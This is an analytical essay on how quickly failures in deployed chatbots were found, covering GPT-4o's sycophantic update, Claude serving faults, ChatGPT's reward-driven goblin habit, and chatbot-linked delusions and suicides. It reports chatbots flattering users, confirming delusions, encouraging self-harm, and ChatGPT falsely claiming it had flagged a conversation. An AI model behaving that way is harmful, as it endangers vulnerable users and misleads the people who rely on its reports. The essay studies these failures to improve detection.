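OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

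User feedback was part of the evidence, so the problem probably took at most three days to discover. People noticed the change even though OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not specially announced it.

OpenAI acted before it had worked out the cause. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the old version without knowing what went wrong. The developers of an open-source program usually have to understand a flaw before they can fix it, and then each user has to install the fix.

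The likely cause was how the model was trained. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

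### Why the tests approved it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with people who try to misuse the model, and a model can flatter users who aren't trying to misuse it.

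OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Even with more users, the test probably could not have caught the fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to judge the result, so the behavior that training had exaggerated was likely to score well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first notice about the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss the fault because users may enjoy compliments at first and tire of them later.

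An average can also hide a minority who strongly dislike a change. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version, and 55% prefer it but 5% strongly dislike it. The new version wins, and the 500 unhappy people barely affect the score. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and 5% of them would be 25 million people. If one in 10,000 of those people complained publicly, there would be 2,500 complaints. Public complaints come mostly from the unhappy minority, so they can reveal a fault that most users like.

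OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release and judge how it behaves, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not told these testers to look for it, and some were more worried about the model's changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such impressions block a release in future. It also added tests for sycophancy. Besides annoying users, flattery may contribute to delusions in some of them.

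The change was sudden, which must have helped people notice it. Anyone who had used ChatGPT on Wednesday could compare it with the version they got on Saturday. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the flattery had grown a little with each one, users would have had no such clear comparison.

### Six faults in Claude

Claude had two periods of faults that took much longer to resolve. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers the first, in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the second, in March and April 2026, when the faults were in Claude Code (the company's programming tool) and two related products.

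| Fault | Start | Fix | Days | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, later up to 16% |
| Stray foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Likeliest next word dropped | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 10 to 18 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, probably also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
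| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Strict limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The 2025 fix dates are approximate, because Anthropic did not finish correcting the routing everywhere until 18 September. Anthropic's incident page from the time, *Model output quality* (2025), also dates the dropped-word fault from 26 August to 5 September, both a day later than the dates used here. For 2026, Anthropic described the circumstances in which each fault occurred but gave no percentages.

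### Complaints that looked like normal variation

The routing fault began when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. For more than three weeks, the fault affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports.

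Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose users find 2% of answers disappointing when everything works, and a quarter of the requests sent to the wrong server get a spoiled answer. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the share of disappointing answers rises from 2% to 2.2%. If 16% do, it rises to 6%, which would be hard to miss.

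Even the smaller rise would have stood out from random variation. By the formula for harms with a background rate, detecting an excess of three standard deviations would take only 45,000 rated answers, and Claude has millions of users. But the number of complaints also changes for other reasons, such as a new feature, a busy week or a widely read angry post. A rise of a tenth is easily lost among those changes, much as a doubling of heart attacks could be lost when nobody knew what share of them doctors reported.

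The fault also affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's next messages were likely to go there too, so one programmer could see Claude become much worse while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the period. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's.

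Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline. The company says the tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right result. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples to study. And it had no good way to match complaints to recent changes in its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the change made that day.

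The stray characters were much easier to recognise as a malfunction than mediocre answers, which a model can give even when nothing is broken. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese. Anthropic corrected this after 8 days, compared with 30 for the routing fault, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because Anthropic was already investigating complaints by the end of August.

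The dropped-word fault was hard to find because it was intermittent. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and chooses at random among the most likely. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find those tokens. On Google's chips, a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

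The compiler bug existed before users saw the fault it caused. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers wrote a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide this bug too. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause of the related problem. The discovery latency therefore runs from August, when users could first encounter the fault. The lifetime of the FFmpeg vulnerability likewise runs from 2010, when a change made an older flaw dangerous.

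### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026 the symptoms users reported again varied, this time with the date and the parts of Claude Code they used, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems.

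One of the three changes was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default before answering, because some users of Claude Code had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message within the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, 34 days after the change. Most of that time passed after the first complaints, while Anthropic tried milder remedies.

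Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session history so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the program to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every later turn. Claude continued the task with less and less record of why it had done things, and it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

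A tester who starts a fresh session and works without a break will never trigger this bug. Anthropic's employees also used versions of the tool that differed from the public one. An internal experiment with message handling made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when employees tested public versions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

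Afterwards Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, and the engineers already knew which change to examine. But it suggests that a better model could have prevented the failure by finding the bug, just as AI search finds old vulnerabilities.

### Removing instructions one at a time

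The last fault came from an attempt to make Claude less wordy. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks, and its evaluations had shown no loss of quality.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. To see what individual lines of the prompt did, it compared scores on the same tasks with and without each line, a method called ablation. On one evaluation, the length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

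Anthropic explains that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Ablation suited this fault because it removes one line and leaves the others in place, so the comparison includes any combined effect. Testing the new instruction alone might have shown no harm.

A loss of 3% is very hard to notice in ordinary use. Suppose that Claude completes 70% of a programmer's tasks without the length limit and 67% with it. A programmer who sets 100 tasks a week would see about 33 failures instead of 30. Even in a controlled comparison, Claude would have to attempt about 4,300 tasks with each version of the prompt before the difference reached three standard deviations (fewer if it attempts the same tasks with both versions and tends to fail on the same ones). So although complaints about Claude Code prompted the investigation, Anthropic found this cause by searching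 for it, and finding it took four days.

User reports mattered more for the other faults. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the tool or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" allowed it to identify and fix the problems. Reproducible examples are more useful to engineers than general complaints that Claude has become worse, because engineers can trace a failing prompt through the system.

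### A growing fondness for goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins took longer to explain, although OpenAI measured it almost as soon as it became noticeable. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

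No single answer could have shown this, because a metaphor about a little goblin is harmless and the only fault was that there were too many of them. If one answer in 10,000 had previously contained a goblin, someone reading 20 answers a day would have seen one every 500 days before the 175% rise and about every 180 days after it. OpenAI could detect the change because it could count the word across many answers and compare the count with that for earlier models. This gave it a background rate, which the people arguing about rofecoxib did not have.

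Measuring the habit did not explain it, and OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at that point. After the launch of GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase. A second analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in answers to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told ChatGPT to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 27 times their proportional share. Drug safety analysts compute a similar ratio from side-effect reports, but OpenAI could calculate it from the answers themselves, so the result did not depend on who chose to report.

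OpenAI then used Codex, its AI programming tool, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher, which nobody had intended, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, so the model writes about them more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for further training, which strengthens the habit.

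In mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

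This case is some evidence against the argument that developers learn from each release in time to improve the next. OpenAI had complaints from users, an employee who correctly suspected which words were overused, and complete data on how often they appeared, and it still carried the habit into another model. It might have worked faster on something dangerous, since mentions of goblins probably didn't seem urgent. But a gradual change in how a model gives advice could also seem unimportant at first, and it would be harder to measure than how often a word appears.

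### How quickly other failures became public

Several other launches failed in public, most of them within days or weeks:

| Product | Release or update | First public reports | Latency | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | By 17 February (test version: November 2022) | At most 10 days | Microsoft considering limits by 17 February |
| Gemini's images of people | About 2 February 2024 | Week of 19 February | At most about 20 days | Paused on 22 February |
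| Google's AI Overviews | Week of 14 May 2024 | About 23 May | About 9 days | Changes announced on 30 May |
| Grok on X | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. Pacific time | 8 July | Under 16 hours | Disabled on 8 July |
| Grok Lite | Date of fault unknown | 19 August 2026 | Unknown | Advice to start a new chat, 20 August |

Some of these latencies are probably overestimates, because news reports show when a failure became widely known, and somebody may have posted an example earlier.

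How quickly Bing Chat's failure was found can depend heavily on the chosen starting point. Microsoft introduced the chatbot on 7 February 2023 (OnMSFT, *Bing Chat one month in*, 2023). Ten days later, the press was describing its angry and confused answers and Microsoft was considering limits on conversations (Prakash, 2023). But a user had already posted a public warning on Microsoft's own forum on 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch (Fortune, 2023). *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Microsoft had been testing an earlier version in India, where it told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft had also spent months trying to correct such answers (The Star, *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose*, 2023). As with the flattering update, the company released the product despite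 an early warning.

The failures found quickly were mostly visible in a single answer, common, and easy to repeat and show to others. In the simple model of discovery through use, these features make it more likely that a use triggers the failure and that the user recognises and reports it. A failure that is easy to repeat is also easier for a second person to confirm.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had nearly all of these features in July 2025. An update late on 7 July led it to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks, and xAI noticed the next morning. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. Grok was replying to people on the social network X, so its answers were public immediately and nobody had to decide whether to report them. xAI then used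 ablation to identify the instructions responsible. One was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

Gemini's faulty pictures were just as easy to recognise and share, but took longer to attract attention. Google had tuned its image tool to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where this made no sense, such as those for particular historical settings. Raghavan (2024) wrote in his apology of 23 February, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, that the tool had launched three weeks earlier. Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* that the pictures went viral in the week of the apology. Perhaps few people had asked for historical scenes until then, or early complaints had reached few people.

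AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, show that users can find even a rare failure if there are enough of them. The Week's *Google unveils 'AI overviews' atop search results* reports that Google began offering the summaries to everyone in the United States the week it announced them. Soon people were sharing summaries that treated jokes as advice, including one that recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the company had tested the feature on typical queries and on a share of real searches, but practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the summary answering that question became famous. Google found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, which could still mean up to about 140 cases per billion such queries.

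Once a strange answer had appeared, anyone could type in the same question. Google also noticed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, so some users had started looking for failures. Others shared faked screenshots, some about dangerous subjects such as smoking in pregnancy, and Google advised people to run the search themselves. Google had made more than a dozen changes by 30 May, the date given for its response in SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024).

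A failure can be obvious and still hard to confirm. From 19 August 2026, some users of Grok Lite received strings of unrelated words, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). TechCrunch could not reproduce these answers. The company behind Grok called the problem "a rare temporary generation glitch" and told users to start a new chat, while its status page showed no incident. Without knowing the cause or when the fault began, nobody outside the company can say whether users found it within an hour or a month.

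Outsiders often have this problem because they don't know when the change behind a complaint was made. On 20 August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described unprompted swearing that its author had noticed over the previous few days, but gave no date for any change to the model. When a company withdraws a product, the time it was available is at least an upper limit on how long the problem took to find. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google removed an AI feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta dropped an Instagram photo tool after a week.

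## Delusions and suicidal crises among chatbot users: a harm with a high background rate

Most of the chatbot failures that users found within days were visible in a single answer. Delusions and suicidal crises are much harder to trace to a chatbot, because people suffered both long before chatbots existed. A delusion is a belief that contrary evidence does not shift, and a user may develop one over thousands of messages, few of which look like a malfunction. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nobody has established how many of these crises chatbots cause.

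### From a warning to the first cases

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial suggesting that chatbots might set off psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, in people already prone to it. He argued that the unease of talking to something that seems alive, but that one knows is a machine, could do this, especially if the machine agreed with far-fetched ideas. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had tried chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. His examples were hypothetical, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and PsyPost reports that there were no verified cases at the time. A year later, Patel and Hussain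 (2024), in *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?*, still found very little discussion of such harms.

The public heard about suicides among chatbot users before it heard about delusions. In 2024 the press covered the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that in August 2025 a Californian family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life.

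Signs of the delusions reached OpenAI in March 2025, when users were emailing its executives about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to a New York Times investigation that the MIT Media Lab also carries. That month, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication during a delusional breakdown. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency about chatbots and delusions or paranoia.

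By mid-2025, newspapers and magazines were reporting one case after another. According to Fortune (2025), Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral and escaped it with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Two cases ended in deaths. One involved a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who believed that OpenAI had killed a being he knew through ChatGPT. The other involved a 56-year-old man whose paranoia ChatGPT appears to have confirmed. Augustin (2025) notes in *KI-assoziierte Psychose* that the second man had a history of alcohol misuse and a previous suicide attempt. Østergaard's July editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), was subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

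| | Delusions | Suicidal crises |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion in print | August 2023 | 2024 or earlier |
| First cases in the press | By mid-2025 | 2024 or earlier |
| OpenAI acknowledges a problem | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| OpenAI estimates how many users show signs | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Evidence of how many cases chatbots cause | Not reached | Not reached |

The July date comes from a hostile commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), which describes OpenAI's admission as belated. In August OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people at risk, including referrals to crisis lines. In September it announced that parents would be able to get an alert if ChatGPT detected acute distress in their teenager (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Seven more lawsuits followed in November, and in December 42 state attorneys general demanded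 safeguards from chatbot makers.

The discovery latency for delusions was about two and a half years, counted from ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT changed many times in that period, and the latency was shorter if a later change caused most of the harm. It would be about a year if the cause was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and only weeks if the cause was the flattering update of April 2025. That update can't be the whole explanation, because the emails and the complaint about the medication came a month before it.

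### What OpenAI's percentages measure

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

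OpenAI counted people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress anyway, so neither figure is an effect size. Estimating an effect size would require comparing users with similar people who don't use the chatbot, or who use a different version of it. The shares would be the same whether ChatGPT had caused none of these crises or a tenth of them, and it may have prevented some others.

In the United States, 5.2% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide, and 14.2 people per 100,000 died by suicide in 2022, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. At that suicide rate, a population of 800 million would have about 114,000 suicides a year, or 2,200 a week, even if no chatbot existed. Many of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, simply because so many people use it. The true rate among ChatGPT's users, who live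 all over the world, is unknown.

If a chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 1,100 more people would die each year. The increase would stand out from chance only after some 630 million user-years, according to the formula for how a high background rate hides a harm, and only if someone counted every death and knew exactly how many to expect. Nobody knows the expected number that precisely, because the background rate itself changes, and the American rate rose by 5% between 2020 and 2022 alone.

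The psychosis figure is also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose the true share was 1 user in 10,000 (0.01%), and OpenAI's system caught all of those users but wrongly flagged another 6 in 10,000. It would then report 0.07%, and six out of seven flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI warns about false positives and adds that some users appear in more than one category. The system may also miss people, such as someone whose delusion sounds like an ordinary conversation about physics.

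OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its guidelines. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automatic grading scored the new model at 92%, compared with 27% for the August version. These figures measure the chatbot's answers, not how many users became ill or recovered. As with the flattering update, OpenAI acted before anyone had confirmed the size of the harm. That was sensible, because agreeing with a frightened person's delusion is a bad answer even if few users turn out to be harmed.

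### Health records

Østergaard's group did the first large study of patients, using a method that Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*. The researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region from September 2022 to June 2025. They looked through more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note and agreed that chatbots might have harmed 38 of the patients. The possible harm involved delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, for instance to ease loneliness.

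Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about one patient in 1,400, but this is not a rate of harm because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The search could find only patients who had raised the subject themselves or whose doctor had happened to ask. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", but he also says that part of the increase over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff. The study had no comparison group, and the same patients might have deteriorated without a chatbot.

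An American study followed in October 2026. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), and they went to the hospital's records to count them. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes on 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026, and kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They sorted 73 patients into three groups:

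| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI in the delusion, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Ordinary chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues conclude that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. The numbers fit that conclusion, but doctors also tend to take a fuller history from patients they have never seen before, and so would hear more about their chatbot use. The team also notes that 24 of the 28 harmful interactions entered the records after the release of GPT-4o, a period that covers a little over half of the study's months. But over the same months, far more people took up chatbots and far more doctors heard of "AI psychosis".

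The 28 patients are 0.013% of the people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt. Bergson and colleagues say this agrees with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. I don't think the comparison is valid.

Any similarity between the Vanderbilt and OpenAI figures is a coincidence, because they measure different things. Vanderbilt's covers more than three years and includes only patients whose doctors blamed a chatbot, while OpenAI's covers users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause.

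Surveys show that many clinicians have encountered the problem. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). A third of the 97 professionals surveyed in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* had encountered it. Clinicians who have seen such a case are more likely to answer a survey about it, so neither result shows how common such cases are.

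### Transcripts and experiments

Chat logs contain details that doctors' notes leave out. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. They used a language model to label the messages and checked 560 by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and more than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, it often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm.

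Many of the 19 came from a support group, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. The results therefore describe bad cases and can't show how often ordinary conversations go the same way. The study also had no control group of long, flattering conversations after which the user was fine.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses these logs to study whether users and chatbots influence each other's delusional messages. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. But with so many messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant. Some of the same pattern could also appear if a user was getting worse for other reasons.

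Experiments can establish cause, but so far they have done so only for something milder than illness. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. Its default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulation to show that even a perfectly rational user can become sure of something false if the chatbot keeps choosing what to say in order to agree. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still select facts that suit the user. Both papers make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that it leads to psychosis.

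### New illness, worse illness or new content

Psychiatrists interpret the same cases in three ways. One interpretation is that chatbots make healthy people ill. Brooks is the best-known example, and Bergson and colleagues put 3 of their 28 patients in this category. The 17 first episodes add little evidence for it, because 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of those 17 did too. By coincidence, some people will also have a first episode soon after they start using a chatbot, because early symptoms of schizophrenia typically appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties, and people of that age are among the keenest users of chatbots.

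Another reading, and the one with the most support, is that chatbots worsen an illness that already exists or is just beginning. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, and delusions were the most common harm in the Danish records. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who had long conversations with a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, though his doctors did not consider it the main cause of the episode. A chatbot could do harm more directly by persuading a patient to stop taking medication, as the mother's complaint alleged.

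On the sceptical reading, the illness would have come anyway and took only its content from the technology of the day. As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed in an "influencing machine", and *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who think that social media platforms read their thoughts. At Vanderbilt, the number of patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use equalled the number whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen. So the appearance of ChatGPT in a delusion is very weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

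Illness may also lead to chatbot use. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed 952 of 1,003 responses to a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used chatbots, 22% of people with a high score for psychosis risk used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. People were surveyed only once, so the results don't show whether heavy use raised the scores or people with unusual and distressing experiences turned to chatbots for company. Many did report using them for emotional support.

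There is even less evidence about suicide. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the real-world effect on young people is unknown. The effect could be harmful or protective, since a chatbot may encourage one person's suicidal thoughts and persuade another to call a crisis line.

### Why discovery was slow

In the simple model of discovery through use, these failures are hard to find mainly because users are unlikely to recognise them. Someone with a delusion believes it, so a chatbot that agrees seems to them to be working unusually well. Relatives often notice first, and Østergaard says most of the inquiries he received came from them. Even a user who has doubts may not manage to report them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read Brooks's entire transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks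 it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI.

Testers had little chance of seeing the problem because it builds up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, without a single tipping point. Zuromski and colleagues found that studies of chatbots and suicide risk rely almost entirely on single exchanges, in which a researcher writes one prompt and the chatbot replies once. Chatbots do much worse when a person reveals the risk indirectly or gradually, as teenagers tend to.

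Doctors rarely asked about chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* adds that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't say what they told it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with grandiose delusions whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Without the phone, her doctors might not have known about the messages. Even with the messages, they had to consider other causes, because she also had a fever and hadn't slept for a week.

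The company also has a copy of such transcripts. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to the same New York Times investigation (republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI had an early hint from a study of heavy users that it conducted with MIT and published in March 2025. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and the idea lapsed for months. Outside the company, the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by AI, has documented almost 300 cases of delusion, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. But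 a support group learns mostly of people who contact it, and as late as October 2025 there was no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms, according to Psychiatric Times (2025).

### What could speed it up

OpenAI's estimates show that a company can search its stored conversations for signs of distress, and OpenAI could have started doing this years earlier. It has since built tools that might find problems nobody specified in advance. Its alignment blog describes a model that reads conversations and flags unexpected behaviour, including cases where the user seems distressed. OpenAI has also given ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs so that it can recognise a risk that emerges over time. This work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet delusions.

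Detection is of little use if nobody can act on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the alerts OpenAI had promised a year earlier had not reached parents. Searching private conversations for signs of mental illness also intrudes on users' privacy, and more thorough searches intrude further.

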